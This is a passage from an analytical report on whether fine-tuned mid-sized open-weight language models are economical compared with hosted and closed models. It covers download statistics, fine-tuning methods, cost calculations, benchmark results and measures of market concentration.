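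OpenRouter's data excludes models that people run on their own machines, and these models are disproportionately small. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that total use of small models may have grown even as their share on OpenRouter fell. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a reply on Mozilla.ai's blog, argues that people probably run many small models locally for translation, summarisation and data processing. The post gives no figures, though, and promotes a product for tracking such use.

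Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for publishing open models. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters received 33.8% of downloads, and all models under 10 billion received about 75%. The next table shows the combined downloads of the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of May 2026, with size based on total rather than active parameters.

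| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Downloads of the top ten together |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | 299 million |
| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B | 844 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama 3.1 8B | 650 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | 276 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama 3.1 70B | 87 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | 78 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | 119 million |

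The range from 7 to 70 billion parameters evidently isn't a single market. Models at the bottom are very popular. At the top, the 50-to-100-billion class has fewer downloads than the class above 250 billion, even though its models are far easier to run. A 70-billion model may be in an awkward position, too big for a typical laptop but less capable than the models a data centre can run.

But downloads are a poor measure of use. Automated software tests fetch small models repeatedly, while a company can download a large model once and serve millions of people with it. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. The sevenfold difference between the second row of the table and the last is therefore weak evidence that people use small models more.

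theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* has an even more lopsided figure, with models under a billion parameters taking 83% of all downloads. But it includes embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search engines and don't write anything. One of these, released years ago, had about 1.55 billion downloads in seven months. Lambert and Brand leave such models out, which makes their figures more relevant here.

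Fine-tuned versions are a better sign of specialisation, because somebody has put work into each one. AI World counted more than 1,700 public fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B and more than 500 each of gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B, and small models dominate its ranking. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from the Qwen family, though derivatives can include compressed copies that nobody has trained further. About 86% of models on Hugging Face have been downloaded fewer than 200 times, so most have hardly any users. Public counts probably miss the most valuable fine-tunes, because a bank that trains a model on its own records has good reason to keep it private.

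### What developers and companies report

*Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a survey that the polling firm SlashData ran with Mozilla in May 2026. Of 1,494 developers adding AI to their applications, 79% used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both. Only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

Developers in the survey most often named infrastructure costs as a difficulty with open models (27%), followed by security, privacy and compliance (26%) and maintenance (24%), according to Mozilla. Only 17% complained that the models weren't good enough, which supports the second premise, and the infrastructure costs are a reason to prefer smaller models. But privacy is supposed to be an advantage of open weights, and it was part of the second most common complaint.

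The survey is limited because its published results don't separate small open models from large ones, and they give a hobbyist's answer the same weight as a telephone company's. Mozilla also campaigns for open source, but it published the unflattering production figures, so there is no particular reason to distrust them.

Large companies probably have the most repetitive work to automate, but their production rate for open models is only slightly higher than that of small businesses. Among professional developers, it rises from 53% at small businesses to 57% at large enterprises, while the rate for closed models rises from 54% to 73%. Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, found in August that open-weight models were still far from the norm in business, though more common in heavily regulated industries.

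Some big users are moving to open models faster. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day, runs around 40% of its AI work on open models and wants to reach 70% within a year, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026). The dating app Tinder expected in January to spend about $1 million on AI in 2026, but by July it was spending at a rate of $10 million a year. It has started sending some of its users' requests to open-weight models. Tinder's chief technology officer thinks today's frontier models are already good enough for about 90% of the company's tasks.

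These cases support the first premise fairly well, since Tinder evidently has a lot of work that won't need next year's best model. They are weaker evidence for mid-sized models, because an open model of any size that matched today's frontier would also meet Tinder's needs. For now, a successor to Kimi K3 is more likely to do that than a model with 30 billion parameters.

### Cheap closed models

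Mid-sized open models also have to compete with the smaller models that closed developers sell. Village's *Closed AI models now dominate the price-performance frontier* (2026) suggests that the open models have been losing. Village, which sells data tools, identified the most capable model available at each of 201 budgets, ranging from 1% to three times the cost of doing a task with GPT-5. That model was open-weight at 41% of the budgets at the end of June 2026, but at only 3% on 31 October. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accounted for most of the change.

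One strong release can reverse this. The open share rose from 7% in June 2025 to 52% three months later, mostly because of one DeepSeek model. But it fell by about half or more in the quarter after each peak, as closed developers released cheaper models.

Village suggests that closed developers have an advantage in distillation. They can train a cheap model on their flagship's outputs before anyone else has access to the flagship, and Claude Haiku 5.5 came out only two weeks after Opus 5.5. An open developer has to distil from a weaker model or break a closed developer's terms.

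Village's measure puts open models at a disadvantage. It counts only the winner at each budget, so a model that is almost as good scores nothing. A company with a repetitive task instead wants the cheapest model that does the task reliably, and it may have fine-tuned that model on its own data. Village also uses prices from hosted services, and acknowledges that open models can be cheaper on a company's own hardware. Widening the range of budgets to between 0.3% and ten times GPT-5's cost raises the open share in October to 16%, because tiny open models still win at the lowest budgets.

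The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* reports that speakers at the publication's San Francisco conference credited both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI with holding down their costs. Patience argues that open-weight models can set the price of AI without winning much of the market. If so, businesses benefit from open models even when they buy closed ones, but the developers of the open models aren't paid for that benefit.

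### Large open models on shared machines

The most serious rival to a mid-sized open model may be a large open model that another company hosts. A business can pay the host by the token and doesn't have to supply the memory to run the model itself. Fireworks, one such host, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, according to SemiAnalysis. That is twice the volume OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

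A host can also serve a large mixture-of-experts model cheaply. When many customers share one copy of the weights, the cost of serving depends less on memory and more on arithmetic. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, so a dense 70-billion model needs 140 billion operations. DeepSeek-V3 is almost ten times as big but needs only 74 billion, because only 37 billion of its parameters are active for each token. The Nvidia paper's claim that small models are 10 to 30 times cheaper compares a 7-billion model with models of 70 to 175 billion. That saving is plausible for a 7-billion model, which needs 14 billion operations per token, but a dense model at the top of the mid-sized range may be no cheaper to serve than a large mixture-of-experts model.

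A company that runs its own model also pays for the processor while it sits idle. Suppose it rents one for $2 an hour, and the processor can produce 2,000 tokens per second with a mid-sized model. At full use, the company pays $48 a day for 173 million tokens, or $0.28 per million. If it needs only 5% of that, each million tokens costs $5.56. If a host charges $1 per million for a large open model, running the mid-sized model is cheaper only when the company uses more than 48 million tokens a day. AT&T uses nearly a thousand times that many, but most companies use far fewer than 48 million.

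The Nvidia researchers accept this objection but think the question is still open. They say that software for sharing processors among several models is improving and that such systems are becoming cheaper to set up. But staffing adds to the cost, since somebody has to keep a private model running.

Defenders of mid-sized models can reply that price isn't the only consideration. Falconer (2026) writes in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better* that health care, legal and financial companies often can't send data to an outside service. Falconer, who works for the software company Confluent, thinks much of the enthusiasm for open models is about control. A company that has downloaded a model can keep using the same version even if the vendor changes its terms or goes out of business.

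Privacy and control are arguments for open weights of any size, though. A hospital could run Ergo on its own servers. At $2 an hour, eight processors cost about $140,000 a year and one costs about $17,500, so the mid-sized model is much easier to justify if it does the job and traffic is low. Open weights also don't give a company full control, because it can still depend on one cloud provider or one chipmaker's software, as theCUBE Research points out.

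Large models can't run on phones and ordinary laptops, so smaller models don't have to compete with them there. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, with no signal. A local model also avoids the delay of sending each request to a distant data centre, which adds up when an agent makes hundreds of requests in a row. But phones and ordinary laptops favour models of around 7 billion parameters or fewer, so this reply again mostly supports the case for the smallest models in the range.

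### Who would build them

Lambert argues in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that competition will push many smaller developers out of the race for general models and into niches, because only the most successful open models get used at all. The niches may not be much safer, because Alibaba already gives away Qwen models in almost every size. According to Lambert and Brand, six of its small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads in February 2026 as everything from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. A start-up that makes a good 14-billion-parameter model for processing invoices has to persuade customers to pay for it when they could fine-tune a free one.

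Open developers are generally short of money. Mozilla estimates that open models account for about a third of the world's AI work but only 4% of the revenue. Mid-sized models are cheap to make, and publishing one costs little in lost sales, because closed developers already sell good small models at low prices. That makes them a natural sideline for Alibaba, Google or Nvidia, which earn their money elsewhere. It is less clear that a company could earn enough from them to survive, unless it also sold fine-tuning and support.

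Developers that specialise in mid-sized models also depend on developers that build large ones, because many of the best mid-sized models were trained using larger models. Closed models are mostly off limits for this purpose, so specialists would have fewer good models to train from if every open developer stopped building large ones.

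## How a mid-sized model is fitted to one task, and how well it then does

A mid-sized model, as released, is rarely good enough at a company's particular job. The case for specialising depends on whether further training can make it match a frontier model on that job for less than the frontier model would cost.

### The training methods

Supervised fine-tuning is the usual starting point. A company collects examples of the task, each with an input x, such as a support ticket, and the output y it wants, such as a good summary. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss

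L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

which adds up a penalty for every token of the output. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is only 0.11. Pre-training uses the same penalty but applies it to all the text. Fine-tuning usually leaves out the tokens of the ticket, because nobody needs the model to write tickets.

Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, since the training program has to store several extra numbers for each one. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. If W is a layer's grid of weights, with d rows and k columns, the tuned layer uses

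W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, often 16 or 32. In a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, W has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, B and A have 65,536 each, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, or 0.78% as many. B starts out as all zeros, so training begins from the unaltered model. Afterwards the company can add BA into W, which makes the tuned model exactly as fast as the original, or keep several adapters and share one copy of W between them.

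LoRA can't make every change that full fine-tuning can, but on narrow tasks it usually does about as well. In *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Medical Text Summarization* (2026), LoRA trained 0.6% of the parameters of Flan-T5-Large, an old and small Google model, and beat full fine-tuning by 43.5 to 40.7 on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN, 2026) reports more mixed results from tuning thirteen open models for customer support at the telephone-software company Dialpad. On four tasks using real calls, full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B averaged 69.1 and LoRA 65.0, but on the newer Qwen3.5-9B LoRA was ahead by 68.6 to 67.6.

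A company that has plenty of tickets but no good summaries can have a stronger model write the summaries. This is distillation again, but of one skill instead of a frontier model's whole range. Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Good Clauses*, trained a contract-reading model on 89,517 labels that a frontier model had written. They used a panel of models to filter out bad labels and checked that each quoted passage appeared in the contract. Any mistakes that get past such checks stay in the training data.

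Reinforcement learning suits tasks where a program can check the result. A common version, called GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts with each other. If attempt k earns a reward R_k, and the rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the attempt's advantage is

A_k = (R_k − μ) / σ

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug eight times, and two of the fixes pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The method therefore works only if the model already succeeds sometimes.

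In *SUMONE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) train SumOne, a model with 2 billion parameters, to summarise the long record of what a search or coding agent has done so far. A summary can't be checked by running tests, so they grade it indirectly. They hide half of the original record and have a second model reconstruct the missing passages from the summary and the visible text. A third model judges how much of the hidden text the reconstruction recovers and how much of the reconstruction is correct. The reward is the sum of these two scores minus a penalty for length, because otherwise copying the whole record would score best.

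Reinforcement learning is usually the most expensive of these methods. In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) describe training a coding model at Ai2 on the work of a teacher model. They calculate that it matched a model from SkyRL, a reinforcement learning project, at a twenty-sixth of the cost. They also note that a student rarely gets much better than its teacher, whereas a strong model can keep improving through reinforcement learning.

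### What it costs to summarise support tickets

Suppose a company wants a short summary of every support ticket. The average ticket has 1,500 tokens, and its summary has 150. The company chooses an open model with 8 billion parameters and needs training examples. Laskar and colleagues had 7,829 for meeting summaries, so 10,000 should be plenty.

The table estimates the cost of making the specialist. Laskar and colleagues measured the training time for an 8-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H200 processors, although their run covered four tasks. The rent of $4.01 per processor-hour comes from Lincoln and colleagues, and the price of Kimi K3 comes from Zhang and colleagues. The labour costs are assumptions.

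| Step | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 10,000 summaries | Kimi K3, at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens | $68 |
| Check 500 of them | Three minutes each, at $40 an hour | $1,000 |
| Train the model | Five runs of 2.1 hours on eight H200s | $337 |
| Set everything up | Two weeks of an engineer's time, at $4,000 a week | $8,000 |

The total is about $9,400, and processors account for less than 4% of it. A model with 32 billion parameters took Laskar and colleagues 13.1 hours, which would raise the cost of five runs to $2,100.

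If one H200 processes five tickets a second, a million tickets take 56 hours and cost $223. That rate uses about 13% of the chip's top speed, which a well-configured server should manage. The next table compares this running cost with the list prices from Anthropic's *Pricing* and from OpenAI. The third column gives the number of tickets needed to recover the $9,400 if the company rents the H200 only when it has a batch to process. The last column is for a company that needs each summary immediately, and so pays $96 a day to keep the H200 running.

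| Closed model | Cost per million tickets | Tickets needed to recover $9,400 | Tickets per day needed to justify a full-time H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $22,500 | 420,000 | 4,300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $18,000 | 530,000 | 5,300 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,000 | 1.1 million | 10,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 or GPT-6 Luna | $225 | Several billion | 428,000 |

The specialist quickly pays for itself compared with a frontier model at any company with a large support department, but practically never does compared with the cheap closed models. One H200 can process at most 432,000 tickets a day, so a company running one full-time would have to keep it almost fully loaded to match Haiku's price per ticket. Anthropic also halves its prices for work that can wait, which brings Haiku down to $113 per million tickets, half the specialist's running cost. It sells Haiku for jobs such as "classification,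 extraction, and routing", the same jobs people recommend specialists for.

A specialised model can quickly lose its cost advantage when cheaper general models appear. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models with Hybrid Post-Processing* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model deployed to check 10,000 call transcripts a day on hardware costing $134 a day. The same work on OpenAI's GPT-4o would have cost about $250, so the specialised model saved 46%. But GPT-4o cost $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, while Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 and $0.50. At Haiku 5.5's prices, the job would cost between $10 and $13 a day.

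The cost of running a model depends as much on the processor's workload as on the model's size. Lincoln and colleagues' contract model cost $0.018 per contract when it processed 24 contracts in parallel. Processing them one at a time raised the cost to $0.147, almost as much as the $0.149 for the cheapest closed model they tested.

A company with few tickets could rent a tuned model from a host that keeps many customers' adapters on one machine. Hosts charge very little for models of this size. Zhang and colleagues list the untuned Qwen3.5-4B at $0.03 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million output tokens, or $68 per million tickets. At that price, the company would save $157 per million tickets compared with Haiku, so it would need to process 60 million tickets to recover the $9,400.

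Price alone rarely justifies a specialised model now. The model has to do the job better than a cheap closed model, or run where a closed model can't, such as on a hospital's own servers.

### Code

Shen and colleagues tested the version of the idea most attractive to programmers, a model tuned to one code base. Their method doesn't require the code to have tests. A teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, starts from a randomly chosen function, makes a change and writes a description of it. It then tries to reproduce the change from the description alone. If the second attempt contains at least half of the lines in the first, the recording of that second attempt goes into the training data, along with a selection of the first attempts.

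They tuned Qwen3-32B separately on 8,000 recordings from each of three large open-source projects, at about $1,300 per project. The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix real reported problems and each fix is checked by running the project's own tests. The table gives the percentage of problems each model fixed, averaged over three runs. Devstral-Small-2 is a 24-billion-parameter general coding model from Mistral.

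| Project (problems) | Tuned 32B model | GLM-4.5-Air (teacher) | Devstral-Small-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Django (231) | 52.2 | 51.2 | 51.3 |
| Sympy (75) | 51.1 | 48.9 | 47.6 |
| Sphinx (44) | 37.1 | 43.5 | 39.0 |

The tuned models roughly matched a teacher about three times their size, which is a good result for $1,300. The specialist's one-point lead on Django was smaller than the variation between runs, and it scored lower on Sphinx. When Shen and colleagues doubled the models' context window, the specialists fell behind Devstral, which had been trained on longer texts.

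They argue that any team could cheaply build a model that beats frontier systems on its own code. Their experiment doesn't show this, because its baselines didn't include a closed frontier model, which would have won easily. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 fixed 96% of the 500 problems in the full test, failing on 20. Even if all 20 were Django problems, it would still have fixed 91% of the Django problems. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's best model.

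Django may be an unfair test of specialising, because its code is public and every general model has probably trained on it. A company's private code is a better test. *Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (2026) tested code completion, where a model fills in the next few lines, on large private code bases. Fine-tuning worked better than using off-the-shelf models, and better than retrieval, which looks up relevant code and adds it to the prompt. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models couldn't reproduce the company's style even with a tailored prompt. But those models are well below the frontier, and completing a few lines is much easier than fixing a bug. A frontier agent can also read through a private code base before it starts work.

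### Summaries

Zhang and colleagues compared SumOne with the obvious alternative of letting the agent summarise its own history. They used the same bug-fixing test and a second test of long web searches. The table gives the percentage of bugs each agent fixed.

| Agent | Full history | Its own summaries | SumOne's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 63 | 56 | 59 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65 | 54 | 58 |
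| GLM-5.3 | 74 | 61 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78 | 66 | 74 |

SumOne, a summariser with 2 billion parameters, is well below the mid-sized range, but it did better than much larger models at summarising their own work. Its training made most of the difference. Without that training, the same model helped the Qwen agent fix only 51% of the bugs. SumOne also beat GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheap closed models from the ticket example, by 46 to 40 on the web searches. The strongest closed models weren't among the agents, so a frontier model might still write better summaries.

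SumOne cut the Qwen agent's cost per bug to $0.071, from $0.286 with the full history kept. These figures leave out the discount, typically 90%, that companies give when a model rereads text it has already processed, so the real dollar saving would be smaller.

Laskar and colleagues found that fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for summarising business meetings from 52.4 to 67.1 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with reference summaries, here from Dialpad's own data. Part of that gain probably comes from the model learning Dialpad's usual phrases. But fine-tuning also raised the average score a Gemini model gave Qwen3-8B's written answers on Dialpad's tasks, from 3.51 to 4.38 out of 5. On public data, the average rose only from 3.92 to 4.11. A fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B also beat several closed models that were given only instructions. The paper's text doesn't name those models, so this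 is weak evidence about the frontier.

Fine-tuning doesn't always help. *Large Language Model-Based Generation of Discharge Summaries* (2025) tested it on summarising hospital stays, a task that draws on many documents. Mistral-7B gained 0.74 percentage points on ROUGE-1, and a Llama model got worse on most measures. The study points to limits on how much text the models could read and write.

For many companies, the relevant comparison is with staff working under time pressure. *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) describes a system that takes notes during support conversations, with each copy of its model running on two A100 processors. Its notes scored 0.871 for completeness, compared with 0.624 for the support staff's own notes.

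### Extraction and classification

Specialised models have looked strongest at extracting facts from documents and sorting documents into categories. In 2024 the start-up Predibase published LoRA Land, which covered 310 LoRA-tuned models of at most 8 billion parameters each. On average they beat GPT-4 by about 10 points across 31 tasks, many of which were of these two kinds. GPT-4 is now very old, but newer studies have found similar results against better models.

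Lincoln and colleagues, who work for the legal software company Onit, tested their own model, Olava Extract, against five closed ones. Each model had to find 26 items, such as the governing law and the notice period, in 24 public contracts that lawyers had labelled. They scored the models by F1, which combines the share of items a model finds with the share of its answers that are right.

| Model | F1 | Cost per contract |
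|---|---|---|
| Olava Extract | 0.842 | $0.018 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.820 | $0.187 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.817 | $0.258 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | $0.456 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.783 | $0.149 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.779 | $0.262 |

Some of these baselines were close to the frontier when the study came out in May 2026, which is rare in this literature, but none is current now. A lead of 0.022 is small for a test with 508 labels, where chance can easily move a score by 0.017. The closed models got no worked examples, while Olava had trained on tens of thousands of labels in the required format. Olava also may not be mid-sized. Lincoln and colleagues call it small because it uses few parameters per token, but they don't give its total size. It ran at 16 bits per weight on two H200s, which could hold up to about 140 billion parameters.

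The margins are larger for sorting documents into a company's own categories. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) tuned Qwen3.5-27B to use a list of 51 subcategories. The tuned model beat frontier models by 15 to 20 percentage points on the main test and by 7.4 points on real documents. Fine-tuning improved its use of valid subcategories by 29.2 points but its choice of the right broad category by only 8.7, so most of the gain was in sticking to the permitted labels. Software can force a closed model to choose from a fixed list, so part of the lead might disappear in practice.

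Some of these tasks need only a very small model. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that models with less than a billion parameters rival frontier models given no examples at relation extraction, which means finding how the people and things in a text are connected. In Laskar and colleagues' study, a tuned model with 0.6 billion parameters averaged 59.3 on Dialpad's tasks, while an untuned model with 32 billion averaged 53.1. If results like these are typical, the best specialised models for extraction may have far fewer than 7 billion parameters.

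However, a specialised model can have a good average score and still be useless. The 8-billion-parameter model that checks call transcripts was 90.6% accurate at judging whether an agent had recorded the outcome of a call correctly, but it answered "pass" for all 53 test cases and so missed all five failures. About two-thirds of its training examples were passes. On another question, 20 synthetic examples of difficult cases were enough to remove every error, so the model's makers could probably fix this problem too, but they had to look beyond the average to notice it.

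### Where specialists fail

Fine-tuning for one task can damage a model's other abilities. Laskar and colleagues tuned Qwen3-8B to write chatbot replies, and it scored 42.3 on that task but only 14.4 on summarising conversations. A model they tuned to label call outcomes scored below 5 on every writing task. Software that sends such a model the wrong kind of request will get a useless answer.

Teaching one skill after another can also erase the earlier ones. Qwen3-8B correctly identified what a customer wanted 99.5% of the time after training on that task, but only 25.9% of the time after full fine-tuning on three more. With LoRA, it was still correct 78.6% of the time. Training on all four tasks together avoided the problem, with a score of 97.7%. Averaging a specialist's weights with those of the original model partly remedies the forgetting and takes little compute. For models with at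 least 4 billion parameters, it lowered the score on the specialist's own task by at most 2.6 points.

Fine-tuned models can also do worse on inputs that differ from their training examples. One of Laskar and colleagues' tasks was to answer questions from a company's help pages. The 200 training examples were simulated, experts wrote the test set, and the two differed in length and format. Full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 49.0 to 39.6. Of the seven models they examined most closely, only the smallest improved. A company that trains a model on last year's support tickets could have the same problem when it launches a new product.

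Long tasks are harder still. *RepoGenesis* (2026) tested whether models could build a complete small web service from a written description. Fine-tuning on 16,396 examples raised Qwen3-8B from 0% to 1.7% of tests passed on the first try in Java, and to 4.4% in Python. That was about level with GPT-5 mini, a small closed model from 2025, but neither model is useful for this task. *From Repositories to Training Environments* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 75.3 on NL2Repo, a different test of building whole projects.

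Small models also have less room to store facts, which is probably why DeepSeek's distilled models lost much more on science questions than on school mathematics. This is less of a problem in extraction, because the facts are in the document. Summaries don't solve the problem. On a test of remembering details from long conversations, a model scored 0.77 when given the full history and 0.47 when given SumOne's summary.

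### When a better general model arrives

The standard objection to specialising is that the next general model will overtake the specialist, and the usual example is BloombergGPT. The financial data company Bloomberg trained this 50-billion-parameter model from scratch in 2023, on a mixture of general text and its own large archive of financial documents. It beat open models of similar size on financial tests. Within months, researchers found that GPT-4 did better on most of the public tests without special training in finance.

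Defenders of specialised models reply that companies no longer need to train one from scratch. When a better open model comes out, a company can repeat its fine-tuning on the new one for a few hundred dollars. BloombergGPT, which was trained from scratch, would have needed another very expensive pre-training run.

A newer base model doesn't always improve the result, though. SWE-smith, an earlier set of training examples for coding agents, brought Qwen2.5-32B to 32.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The same project's examples brought the newer Qwen3-32B to only 25.6%, barely above the 24.4% it scored before tuning. Shen and colleagues think SWE-smith's design suited the older model. A company that switches to a new base model has to test everything again and may have to redo its training data.

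The reply also holds only if somebody keeps publishing good base models. Most of the specialised models in these studies began as Alibaba's Qwen models, and in March 2026 Interconnects described Qwen's future as uncertain because key staff had left the company. Alibaba has released several more Qwen models since then, but the field is fragile because it relies so heavily on one company's willingness to publish its models.

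Whether the objection is right depends on what gives the specialist its advantage. BloombergGPT's advantage was general knowledge of finance, which larger models learned anyway. Dialpad's specialists had learned the company's own conventions, such as which of 30 labels its staff would give a call. Even a better general model can't infer those. Increasing Qwen3 from 4 to 32 billion parameters raised its score on Dialpad's tasks by 11 points without tuning but by less than 2 with tuning, so extra ability hardly mattered once a model had learned the conventions.

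A company can also explain its conventions to a frontier model by putting a few dozen examples in the prompt. This used to be expensive because the company paid for the model to process the examples again with every request. Cheap closed models and discounts for repeated text have made it much cheaper. Few of these studies tested this approach properly, but for classification and extraction, a cheap closed model with good examples is probably the most serious competitor to a fine-tuned mid-sized model.

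### How soon small models reach old frontier scores

Specialised models improve partly because the base models they are built on improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open models that fit on a single gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The small open models performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 12 months earlier.

In Epoch's data, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in December 2024. Just under eight months later, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters scored 53. The lag was longer on a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. The same model still trailed o1 there and had only just passed the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from nine months earlier. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to target particular benchmarks, so the lag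 in real use may be somewhat longer.

Epoch AI hadn't listed an update by the end of October 2026, but *The LLM Time Machine* offers some newer evidence. It tracks the best open models that run on one laptop with 128 GB of memory. In September 2024 the best had 72 billion parameters and scored 71 on MMLU-Pro. By April 2026 it was Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 86 and would also fit on the RTX 5090. In Epoch's data, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached 86 about 13 months earlier, in March 2025. This is one person's test on a benchmark where the best models already score near the maximum, so it can't show whether the lag has changed since 2025.

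In a talk that AI Engineer (2026) summarises, the engineer Ahmad Osman expects a model as capable as GLM-5.2 to run on one RTX 5090 by late 2027, and calls this conservative. GLM-5.2 roughly matched a closed model from February 2026 on short security tasks, so if Osman is right, a gaming computer would reach that level of ability a little under two years after a closed model first did. That delay would be acceptable for summarising tickets, but long for work that needs the best model available.

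## What each path would do to the concentration of AI

Concentration in AI can mean market share, the proportion of use or revenue that goes to a few companies. It can also mean possession of the strongest capability, because a company whose model is far ahead has power even if it sells little. A third meaning is control over inputs such as chips and cloud data centres. An open-weight model can reduce one kind of concentration without changing the others. For example, a cheap Chinese model may take business from OpenAI and still run on Nvidia's processors in Amazon's data centres.

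### How economists measure it

The usual measure of market share is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. It squares each company's percentage share and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a monopoly scores 10,000 (100²) and a hundred equal-sized companies score 100. Dividing 10,000 by a market's score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce that score. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800, according to a study in *Artificial Intelligence* that applies the index to the whole AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026).

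Suppose three closed developers have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market. If an open-weight model takes 30% of all use, drawn from the three in proportion to their shares, they keep 35%, 21% and 14%. The new concentration index depends on how one counts the open model's share.

| What the index counts | Sum | HHI | Equal-sized companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use, before the open model | 50² + 30² + 20² | 3,800 | 2.6 |
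| Use, by developer | 35² + 21² + 14² + 30² | 2,762 | 3.6 |
| Use, by seller, if ten hosts share the open model's use equally | 35² + 21² + 14² + 10 × 3² | 1,952 | 5.1 |
| Revenue, by seller, if closed models cost six times as much | 46.7² + 28² + 18.7² + 10 × 0.67² | about 3,300 | 3.0 |

Counting by seller makes sense for questions about price, because ten hosts selling the same model have to compete with each other, but counting by developer makes more sense for questions about who decides what the next model is like. In the last row, the open model has 30% of the use but under 7% of the revenue, so the closed developers have lost a lot of traffic but very little of their share of revenue.

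Real figures vary just as much. Akimitsu calculates an index of 1,149 from each provider's share of use on OpenRouter in July 2026. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, weighted developers on the same marketplace by revenue and got about 3,500 for the last quarter of a sample that ended in May. OpenRouter therefore looks like a market of almost nine equal companies by use and about three by revenue. Anthropic had the highest revenue in 106 of the 116 weeks they studied. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) gets only about 360 for AI models, but it counts business relationships and notes that weighting by revenue would probably give a higher figure.

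The share held by the top few models can be misleading too. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Ding and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 1% of the models on Hugging Face account for 99% of the downloads. This mostly shows that hardly anyone uses the other 99% of models, and it can be consistent with very low concentration. The site has almost two million models, so 1% is nearly 20,000. If those models shared the downloads equally, the index would be about 0.5 out of 10,000.

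Adding up downloads by developer is more informative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) did this for 851,000 models on Hugging Face. It counted at most one download per user per day, and its main trends exclude models more than a year old because automated software keeps downloading them. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022 but only a marginal share by 2025, as volunteers, online communities and Chinese companies took their place. Concentration started to rise again in 2025, as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together took 14% of recent downloads.

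### If open models stay near the frontier

A customer with a good alternative will pay extra only for what the alternative can't do. Suppose a closed model does a job worth $100 to a company, and an open model that costs $5 does it less well, producing a result worth $80. The company gains $75 by using the open model, so the closed developer can charge at most $25. If no open model could do the job, the developer could charge up to $100.

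*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) formalises this argument. In its model, open-weight alternatives lower the fees a closed developer can charge but don't change how much anyone invests in safety, because they affect how the developer and its customers divide the gains but not which level of safety is most profitable. This assumes the open model behaves just like the closed one, and a closed developer running out of money might still cut its safety work.

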